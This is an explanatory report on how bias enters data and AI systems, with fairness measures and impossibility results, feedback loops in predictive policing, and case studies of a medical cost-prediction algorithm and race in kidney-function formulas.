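# How bias in data and AI systems changes over time, and whether attempts to correct it work

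## What bias means in data and AI systems, and where it can be corrected

Bias in data is a systematic difference between what a dataset records about groups of people and what is true of them, or what a fair record would show. Bias in a model is a systematic difference in how it scores, describes or makes decisions about those groups. A model can inherit bias from its data, introduce new bias or, after a correction, show less bias than the data did. Each time companies and public agencies retrain a system on newer records, build a larger one or use one for a new purpose, the bias may shrink, persist, grow or shift to another group. People have tried to correct bias at nearly every stage, from choosing whom to survey to passing laws. How well these corrections have worked has depended a good deal on the kind of bias.

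### How a model learns from examples

Most of these systems are built with machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from past cases instead of following one that a person wrote. For example, a bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan gathers records of past borrowers. Each record holds features (income, address, years in the job) and a label, which is the outcome to predict (repaid or not). During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the labels. The bank keeps some records out of training as test data and checks the model's predictions against them. The finished model usually outputs a score, such as a 70% chance of repayment, and someone at the bank has to choose the threshold above which the bank lends.

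A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from text in much the same way. The features are the words so far, and the label is the next word.

Training fits a model's predictions to its labels. If the labels are wrong about one group, a model that scores as more accurate against those labels reproduces the error more closely.

### How bias gets in

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical engineers whose problems look alike. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves because it previously had too few to learn from. The other has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more records of women, but the model's ratings don't change because it learned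 from human assessors' scores, and more scores from the same assessors carry the same bias.

The smile detector was an example of unequal representation. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs used to train many image classifiers, is a real case. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on several categories, including "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries such as Pakistan or India. Even with a perfectly proportional sample, a model can perform poorly on a group that makes up 5% of the population, because the sample contains few examples of that group.

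Representation may matter less than people commonly assume. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used seven datasets, five with tables of personal or local records and two with medical images. They altered the training data in controlled ways and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data hardly changed the gap between groups in how often the models correctly identified positive cases. In an income dataset, the gap between men and women stayed at 8 or 9 percentage points, and it reached 21 only when they removed every woman.

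Label bias, which is error in the recorded outcome that differs by group, did far more damage. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, the same gap grew from 8 points to 21, which was as much harm as leaving women out altogether. Relabelling all the high-earning women widened it to 55. Outside the laboratory, label bias tends to come from using a convenient proxy, such as arrests to measure crime or painkiller prescriptions to measure pain.

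Deleting the column for sex or race does not reliably help, because other columns, such as first name or browsing history, can act as proxies that carry information about the trait. Ceccon and colleagues measured the strength of proxies by how well the remaining features could predict the trait, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The income data scored 0.93 for sex, and a set of chest X-rays scored 0.998. In two datasets that scored below 0.7, even flipping every positive label in the disadvantaged group produced no statistically significant change in the gap. This is probably because a model can reproduce bad labels for one group only if it can distinguish the groups. When it could not, the bad labels lowered recognition in both groups.

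Selection bias concerns which people or events get into the data, not just how many. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) started with student records in which men and women passed at nearly equal rates, treated these as fair, and then removed some of the students. Removing students at random from one group had almost no effect. In another version, they removed mainly the weaker members of one group, as happens when only the best-qualified women apply for jobs in a male-dominated field. In a third, they removed mainly successful students from one group and unsuccessful students from the other. When the models had plenty of data and informative features, only extreme distortions affected them much. When the researchers removed the most informative features, the models relied on the gender column and a gap appeared between the groups.

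These findings come from groups so similar that a model learns nearly the same pattern from the people who remain in the data as it would from those who are missing. Weddings in Lahore and Los Angeles look much less alike, which is probably why representation mattered so much for ImageNet.

Accurate records of an unequal world can also be called biased. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match the facts, but Google changed its results to show more women. This is usually called *historical bias*. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) states that the label assumes the recorded quantity should not, in principle, depend on the group. Anyone who accepts the recorded differences as legitimate will see no bias here, and more data cannot settle that disagreement.

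Bias can also enter after the data are collected. Suresh and Guttag list three ways: fitting one model to groups whose illnesses progress differently, testing a system on people unlike those it will be used on, and using its output in a way its builders did not plan for, as when a judge misinterprets a risk score.

Researchers distinguish between *allocative* and *representational* harm. Allocative harm occurs when people lose money or opportunity, as when a lender turns down good applicants from one group. Representational harm occurs when a system repeats a stereotype, even if nobody loses money or opportunity, as when a search engine shows advertisements about criminal records more often beside African American names. Error rates work well for decisions, but descriptions are harder to score because there is often no correct answer, such as which gender a nurse in a story should be.

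### One table of counts

The common measures of bias in decisions are all calculated from the same few counts. Suppose a model flags people who probably have some property, and that 50% of one group of 1,000 people and 20% of another group of 1,000 have it. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people who have the property, and 80% of the people it flags have it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
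| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 40 |
| Correctly unflagged | 400 | 760 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the system flags, approves or selects. With 500 of 1,000 people selected in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B, the rates are 50% and 20%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so group B's is 0.4. In US hiring, a ratio below 0.8 draws scrutiny under federal guidelines, though these may not last. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's decades-old guidance on unintended discrimination has gone to the White House for review.

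The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged people who should not have been flagged. It is 20% in both groups, with 100 of 500 in group A and 40 of 200 in group B. The *equal opportunity gap* is the difference between groups in the share of true cases the model flags. It is zero here because the model flags 80% of true cases in each group. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who should not be flagged but are flagged anyway. It is 20% in group A (100 of 500) and 5% in group B (40 of 800).

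So a defender of this model can point to two measures on which it treats the groups identically, while a critic can use the same figures to show that an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged.

### What the incompatibility results rule out

The fourfold difference follows from the true rates. Write *p* for the share of a group that truly has the property, FDR for the false discovery rate and TPR for the share of true cases that the model finds. Correct flags then make up a share *p* × TPR of the group. Each correct flag comes with FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the 1 − *p* who lack the property gives the false positive rate:

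FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the false positive rates must differ by the same ratio as the first factor, four to one.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not reoffend. The tool's maker answered that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. Both claims were right. The data cover 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black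 defendants and 39% for white defendants. Matching the false positive rates while keeping the ratings equally reliable would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who did reoffend. Chouldechova thought it better, at least in some cases, to let the reliability of the ratings differ a little between the groups.

She also cautioned that the recorded outcome depends on who gets caught, a problem that extends well beyond COMPAS. According to FBI figures, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, every rate in the comparison is inaccurate.

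Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that of the people in either group with a score of 30%, 30% are true cases. True cases should get the same average score in both groups, and so should everyone else. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its true rate. Call the average score of true cases *y* and that of the others *x*, and the two groups in the table give

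0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.2.

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the true rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist. Perfect prediction and equal true rates are the only two exceptions to the theorem, which applies to scores produced by any method, including human judgement. The same argument shows that calibrated scores can't have equal averages across whole groups when the true rates differ, because each group's average score must match its true rate.

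If true rates differ between groups and a model flags some cases correctly and others wrongly, its false discovery rate, its false positive rate and its rate of finding true cases cannot all be equal across the groups. Similarly, scores cannot meet all three of Kleinberg's conditions when true rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

Improving one measure does not always worsen another, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the model had initially flagged only 88 people in group B, 80 of them correctly. Lowering the threshold for group B until the model flags 200, 160 of them correctly, gives the results in the table above. Every measure improves: the equal opportunity gap falls from 40 points to zero, the gap in false discovery rates from 11 to zero, and the gap in false positive rates from 19 to 15, while the impact ratio rises from 0.18 to 0.4.

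Whether a model can come close to equality on every measure depends on how much difference people will tolerate. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that near-equality on all three of their conditions requires nearly equal true rates or nearly perfect prediction, but they said little about how near. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used a fine grid to count the combinations of error rates that keep three measures within a set tolerance. Across all pairs of true rates, they found 3,640 combinations at zero tolerance and 199,314 at ten points. At five points, many combinations remained when the true rates were less than 20 points apart, which covers many real cases but not groups A and B.

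On real data, Bell and colleagues found workable selections for most of the tasks they tried, but none for some, such as German exam results among rural and urban students in Ukraine. Their results show only that such selections exist. They picked people whose outcomes they already knew, and a model that has only the features may not be able to find the same set. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) provide more practical evidence in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. They adjusted the outputs of trained models and narrowed gaps in selection, error rates and the reliability of flags at the same time, with little loss of performance. Legast and colleagues also saw several measures improve together, but they had chosen data with nearly equal true rates, which is one of the theorem's exceptions.

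### Where someone can step in

Roughly in the order in which a system takes shape, people can intervene at these points:

1. Collecting data: deciding whom to record, and seeking out people whom the existing records miss.
2. Choosing the target: deciding which recorded outcome stands in for the thing of interest.
3. Weighting or filtering data: counting some records more heavily, repairing labels, dropping records.
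4. Training: adding a penalty for gaps between groups to the error that training minimises.
5. Setting thresholds: choosing the score at which a decision tips, sometimes separately for each group.
6. Post-training: training a language model further, after its first pass through large text collections, to shape how it responds.
7. Prompting: writing instructions that a language model receives along with each request.
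8. Editing a model's internals: finding the numbers inside a trained model that encode, say, race, and altering them.
9. Auditing: measuring the gaps in a working system and reporting them to someone who can act.
10. Human review: having a person check or overrule the output.
11. Law: forbidding some practices, requiring others, and giving the people affected a way to complain.

Researchers have not spread their effort evenly, even within the first three. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 79 papers on corrections to data, of which 41 were primary studies and the rest surveys. Of the 41, 35 repaired an existing dataset, six dealt with gathering new data, and none did both. The most popular repair was removing bad records or giving them less weight, with 23 papers, against 13 that worked on the quality of labels. Those priorities look reversed,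 because wrong labels did much more harm in the experiments of Ceccon and colleagues.

A correction that suits one kind of bias can make another worse. Legast and colleagues tested eight corrections. Reweighting the records so that both groups show the same success rate worked very well against selection bias. Changing the labels of borderline cases helped when the original labels were wrong, but when the labels were right and the selection was biased, it made correct labels wrong and often opened a new gap in the opposite direction. Deleting the gender column did well in most of their tests, but they had picked data in which success barely depended on gender, and they expected it to do worse where proxies for gender are strong.

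### How to tell whether a correction worked

Anyone who reports that a gap has narrowed needs to state the baseline, which might be the same model before the correction, the people who made the decisions before there was a model, or no system at all. A hiring model can be more biased than its corrected version and still less biased than the managers it replaced. They also need to name the groups compared, because a gap between men and women can close while one between younger and older women opens. They need to name the measure too, because when groups differ in their true rates of the outcome, at least one measure will nearly always show a gap.

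The records used to calculate the measure can also mislead. When Legast and colleagues put biased labels into both the training and test data, the two corrections that came closest to the fair outcomes looked poor, and three that looked good had lost a great deal of accuracy. The researchers knew the fair outcomes only because they had added the bias themselves, and a bank or a court rarely has that information.

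The same reduction in a gap between groups can affect people differently, so it also has to be clear whether anyone became better off in absolute terms. In the example of groups A and B, suppose the false positive rates must match at 5%, with 80% of flags still correct. The model must then flag only 125 people in group A, 100 of them correctly, and nothing changes for group B. If a flag brings a loan, 300 creditworthy people in group A lose theirs and no one gains, which is called levelling down. If a flag brings a police search, 75 innocent people in group A avoid one, but 300 more offenders are missed.

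A system, or a change to it, *reduces* bias when the gap on the chosen measure is narrower than under a named alternative, and *worsens* bias when the gap is wider. It *entrenches* bias when it preserves a gap that would otherwise have faded or that someone could otherwise have corrected. This can happen through a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the records that it or its successor learns from.

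## Predictive policing: police records that shape later records

Police learn of a crime when someone reports it or when an officer comes across it. What officers come across depends on where they patrol, so software that uses past records to direct patrols also affects later records.

PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and the University of California, Los Angeles. It became the most widely used software of this kind in the United States, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*. It divides a city into boxes about 500 feet across and marks the ones with the highest predicted crime for extra patrols. The prediction uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and it borrows from a model of earthquake aftershocks:

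predicted rate = μ + the sum, over past incidents, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the incident)

Here μ is the usual rate in the box, θ is the number of further crimes that each crime tends to set off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The formula doesn't include race or the number of officers in the box. Ten incidents found by ten patrols therefore count the same as ten found by one patrol.

### The Oakland simulation

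Measuring how far police records differ from actual crime requires crime data that does not come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, chose drug use because a national health survey covers it. They combined the survey with a synthetic population matching the demographics of Oakland, California, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in two clusters, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, as elsewhere in the city. Most residents of these clusters were non-white and had low incomes.

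Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have directed patrols at black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, and at people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

The old records alone produced this gap, without any feedback. In a second run, the researchers added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and let it learn from the additions. Predicted crime in the targeted squares rose steadily relative to the rest of the city. The researchers assumed the 20% figure and did not base it on a measurement of what patrols find.

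According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the study used drug crime because an outside measure of drug use existed, and that its second run would show a loop even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. This is a fair defence of the finding of a loop, but the twofold racial gap describes drug records and may not hold for burglary.

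### Two areas and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. They modelled the police records as an urn containing a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

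Suppose the officer finds a crime on 11% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to A 11/21 of the time, or 52.4%. When half the balls are red, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is 0.5 × 0.11 = 5.5%, and the chance of adding a black one is 5%. So 52.4% of new balls are red, which is the right answer, but it also tips the urn above half. The next patrols go to A slightly more often and find more crime there for that reason alone. If *s* is the current share of red balls, then

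share of new balls that are red = 0.11*s* / (0.11*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*))

This is higher than *s* whenever *s* is between 0 and 1, so the share of patrols going to A tends towards 100%. If the two crime rates are equal, new balls arrive on average in the same proportions as those already in the urn. The urn then settles at a random split that depends on the balls it started with, and the officer never learns that the crime rates are equal.

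But the urn can take a very long time to approach this limit. If each draw had its average effect, an urn that began with 100 balls of each colour would need to hold more than three trillion balls before 90% were red. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck matter far more than the one-point difference in crime.

The split moves faster when the rates are further apart. It also moves faster when old records are dropped, because the early ones no longer slow the change. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with two Oakland areas that had 609 and 379 past incidents and estimated true rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to the first area converged to 100%, when the correct share was 56.7%.

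### Discounting what heavy patrols find

Their correction adds one step. When the officer finds a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. If 90% of the balls are red, this discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. The chance of adding a red ball becomes *s* × 0.11 × (1 − *s*), and that of adding a black one becomes (1 − *s*) × 0.10 × *s*. Both contain *s* × (1 − *s*), which cancels, so new records arrive in the ratio 11 to 10 regardless of how often the officer goes to each area.

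| Patrols sent to A | New records from A, uncorrected | New records from A, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 70% | 72.0% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 52.4% |

The urn therefore converges to 52.4%, the correct share. Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

A police force could apply the correction without access to the software's code by filtering the records before they reach it. Ensign and colleagues tested this with PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of one year each. The share of patrols varied widely between runs without the filter, but hovered around the correct value with it, though still with a lot of noise.

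The correction assumes that an officer who visits an area finds crime at its true rate. If officers stop and search more people per visit in area A, that area's records stay inflated after the discount. Ensign and colleagues acknowledged that their solution might not work in such cases.

### Whether victims' reports solve the problem

Vendors often answer that their software relies on crime reports from the public, which patrols do not generate. Victims and witnesses do supply about 80% of crime reports, and police on the scene about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

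In the urn model, such reports help a great deal. If they match true crime and carry half the weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, which is close to the correct 56.7% and far from 100%. But people in some places report a much smaller share of the crime they suffer than people in others.

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, based on a survey of residents. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in half a year, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police. The researchers deleted the unreported crimes from the simulated data and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day, the model picked the 50 squares, one kilometre across, where it predicted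 the most crime.

Usaquén had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting, and the model gave it only about a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got about 26% too many. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model picked it. A simple moving average did about as badly, so the errors came more from the data than from the choice of model.

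The experiment did not simulate police patrols, so the bias arose without a feedback loop, and it would persist for as long as reporting rates differed between districts. Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares within a district, because the survey could not show which streets the missing crimes came from.

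It is also hard to predict which groups unequal reporting will hurt. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were black, against 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. When PredPol's method learned from all crimes recorded in 2018 and 2019, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods. The study also simulated the older practice of sending officers to wherever a simple map shows the most past crime, which had feedback problems too. PredPol-style prediction was fairer and more accurate than the older practice on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so the ranking might reverse in a longer run.

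### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence against the loop comes from three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The map came at random from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on the other days. The proportions of black, Latino and white people arrested did not differ significantly, either in the divisions as a whole or inside the boxes. On algorithm days, total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. The researchers attributed this to the algorithm choosing places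 with more crime, since arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% on algorithm days against 14.9% on the others. The Markup (2021) notes that PredPol's founders conducted the study.

The trial was a reasonable test of whether the software immediately made arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. It could not show whether those maps were fair, and Brantingham and colleagues said it could not show whether arrests in general were fair either. It also could not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and only 1.6% of the LAPD's contacts with the public lead to an arrest.

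The experiment was a poor test for a feedback loop that builds up over months. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, so the maps for both could draw on the same records. A slow distortion of those records would have affected both and largely cancelled out of the comparison. The algorithm also learned from reported crimes, not arrests, so the doubled arrests in its boxes had little chance to influence its later predictions. Brantingham and colleagues thought there might be reason for pessimism about a system that learned from arrests or from offences that police enforce at their discretion.

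Patrols don't always generate many records. In a Pittsburgh trial that Akpinar and colleagues describe, 20,000 hot-spot patrols produced four arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 24% in long-standing hot spots and 34% in temporary ones. If patrols mainly deter crime, reports from those places should fall and the software should send officers elsewhere. The trial's report, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), still recommended choosing patrol locations at random from long-standing hot spots with similar predicted risk, to reduce disparities between communities with similar needs.

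### Withdrawals, legal limits and current use

The LAPD dropped PredPol in April 2020. Its chief said the reason was the financial crisis caused by the pandemic, not activists' complaints of bias, BuzzFeed News reported. The department's inspector general had already found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. A later analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime, according to the R Street Institute.

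Systems that score people instead of places have faced more legal trouble. Chicago stopped using its "heat list" of likely shooters and victims in 2019, after its inspector general criticised unreliable scores and penalties for arrests that never led to a conviction. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies repeatedly visited residents an algorithm had flagged. The sheriff's office settled a lawsuit in 2024, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and agreed to end the programme permanently.

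The European Union's AI Act has banned systems that forecast crime by profiling individuals since February 2025, but the ban largely does not cover software that scores only places. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, PredPol's home city, became the first American city to ban all predictive policing. Elsewhere in the United States, the main limit is the Fourth Amendment, which requires police to have specific grounds for suspicion before they stop someone. Legal scholars worry that officers will treat a computer's flag as sufficient grounds, and courts have only begun to consider the question.

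Stand-alone products have become less common, but prediction has moved into broader police software. Amnesty International UK's *UK police forces supercharging racism*, from February 2025, found that at least 32 British forces had used geographic crime prediction. In the United States, Geolitica's clients went to SoundThinking, which sells a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter.

Ensign and colleagues tested their correction in simulations, not in a working police force. SoundThinking advertises a different remedy. Its *Smarter Patrol Starts Here* states that ResourceRouter uses only types of crime that the public typically calls in and leaves out those that depend on police presence. In the urn model, this amounts to giving discoveries no weight. That would stop the loop but leave the distortion that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá.

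Software that corrected for unequal reporting would help only if officers followed its advice. González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, a preliminary draft, asked 182 Colombian police captains which of two fictional neighbourhoods had more crime. In one example, 120 reports at a 75% reporting rate mean 160 crimes, while 100 reports at a 50% rate mean 200. The captains chose correctly 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, and 41% of the time when it did not. An algorithm that adjusted for reporting rates did not improve their answers on average, because the captains who ignored those rates also overrode its advice.

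## Medical risk scores: changing what is predicted and dropping race from a formula

American health insurance records list the care that patients received and what it cost, so they miss untreated illness, much as police records miss crimes that nobody reports or discovers. Someone who is ill but rarely sees a doctor will have a short record and low costs. Many US hospitals and insurers nevertheless use predicted cost to decide which patients are sick enough to need extra help.

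### Predicting cost in place of illness

The extra help comes from care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital.

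The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

The researchers counted the chronic illnesses that black and white patients with the same score had in the year the score was meant to predict. At the cut-off for automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 active conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Their diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia were more severe.

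The score was close to fair as a prediction of cost. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The problem was using cost as the label, because among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, black patients cost $1,801 a year less. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would therefore have ranked many black patients below white patients who were no sicker.

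### Simulated and realised gains

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a hospital can't know when it selects patients.

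A second experiment came closer to what a hospital could do. The researchers trained three models on the same kind of claims data, again without race, and changed only the label each model learned to predict.

| Label the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
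| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were black. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still have preferred the old label. The new label may still understate illness among people with poor access to care, because it counts diagnosed conditions and patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

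The reported 84% fall in bias comes from a third test. The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same, and the excess fell to 7,758.

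All three results are estimates of what would have happened on past records, so they don't measure how many patients actually got into a programme because of the change. When the study appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a better label, which they hoped to include in a future version.

The study measured one correction that was already in use, the doctors' review. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Picking people at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Picking those with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors could see more of each patient's record than the score, but they corrected little of the score's bias.

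### How a race term delayed kidney transplants

Unlike the cost algorithm, the standard formula for kidney function used race explicitly, and this also put black patients at a disadvantage.

Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood using a formula that combines a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The result, called eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), is given in millilitres per minute. Above 90 is normal for most adults under 60, and patients below 15 eventually need dialysis or a transplant. The formula used to raise the result by about 16% to 21% if the patient was black, according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026). The adjustment came from studies in the 1990s that found more creatinine in black participants' blood, which researchers attributed to greater muscle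 mass. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls that explanation a misconception and a stereotype.

In the United States, adults on the kidney waiting list start to collect waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis. Waiting time is a major factor in who gets the next kidney. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose eGFR is 19 without the race term, low enough to qualify, but 22 with it. If the race term raises the estimate by 16%, the race-free estimate has to fall to 17.2 before the official one reaches 20. A patient whose race-free estimate is falling by four points a year would reach the threshold about eight months later because of the race term.

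In 2021 two American kidney organisations recommended a formula that does not use race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national waiting list, banned race-based formulas for its purposes from July 2022. The ban did not restore the waiting time that people already on the list had lost.

### Crediting lost time

In January 2023 the OPTN began requiring every kidney transplant programme to search its list for black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-free formula, and to backdate their waiting time. The committees that developed the policy had first proposed making this voluntary, but public commenters overwhelmingly favoured a requirement.

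Howell (2024) found in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* that 13,528 patients received credits in the first year, with a median of 1.7 years per listing. By June 2025 the total had reached 21,119, according to a Reuters report by Lapid. The credits are large compared with the average wait, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts at three to five years.

They are also larger than the delay that the formula alone seems to have caused. DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* describes a study of patient records that put the median delay at half a year. The two figures cover different patients, but the rules probably explain part of the difference. Normally, someone with a low eGFR who isn't on dialysis builds up waiting time only from the day they join the list. A credited candidate's waiting time starts with the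 first blood test that would have qualified them without the race term, even if they joined the list years later. A white patient with the same test result and an equally late referral gets no credit for those years.

Before the policy passed, some committee members objected to this and wanted to exclude candidates who had qualified through dialysis, because late referral affects patients of every race. Others replied that an inflated eGFR could have caused the late referral. No one can tell from old blood tests which explanation applies to a given patient, and the committees chose to include these candidates.

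### What happened to transplants

Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, compared the 14 months before the credits began with the 14 months after. The rate of transplants from deceased donors increased significantly for black adults, but not for other candidates with similar characteristics and time on the list.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues reported a similar result in March 2026, using a longer period, from January 2022 to June 2025, and 181,314 candidates. They estimated 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of black candidates, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, and found no significant change for other candidates. An editorial published with the study took this as evidence against "zero-sum concerns", but Khazanchi told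 Oza that more kidneys had become available in those years.

When the number of kidneys is fixed, moving one person up the transplant list moves someone else down. But American hospitals carried out 54,621 kidney transplants in the two years after July 2022, up from 49,296 in the two years before, according to *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024). The share that went to black recipients rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Had that share stayed the same, black patients would have received about 980 fewer transplants and everyone else about 980 more. White patients still received more transplants than before (21,843, up from 20,998), so no large group lost in absolute terms.

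The effect of the policy is also hard to isolate in Li's figures. Among black candidates, the chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%, while it rose by about a point for white and Hispanic candidates. But for Asian candidates, who weren't eligible for credits, it rose from 18.0% to 21.3%, about as much as for black candidates. The race-free formula and the credits also overlapped in time, so Li's comparison can't separate their effects. The studies by Lyden and Khazanchi are better evidence of the credits' effect, since both examined trends around the date the credits began.

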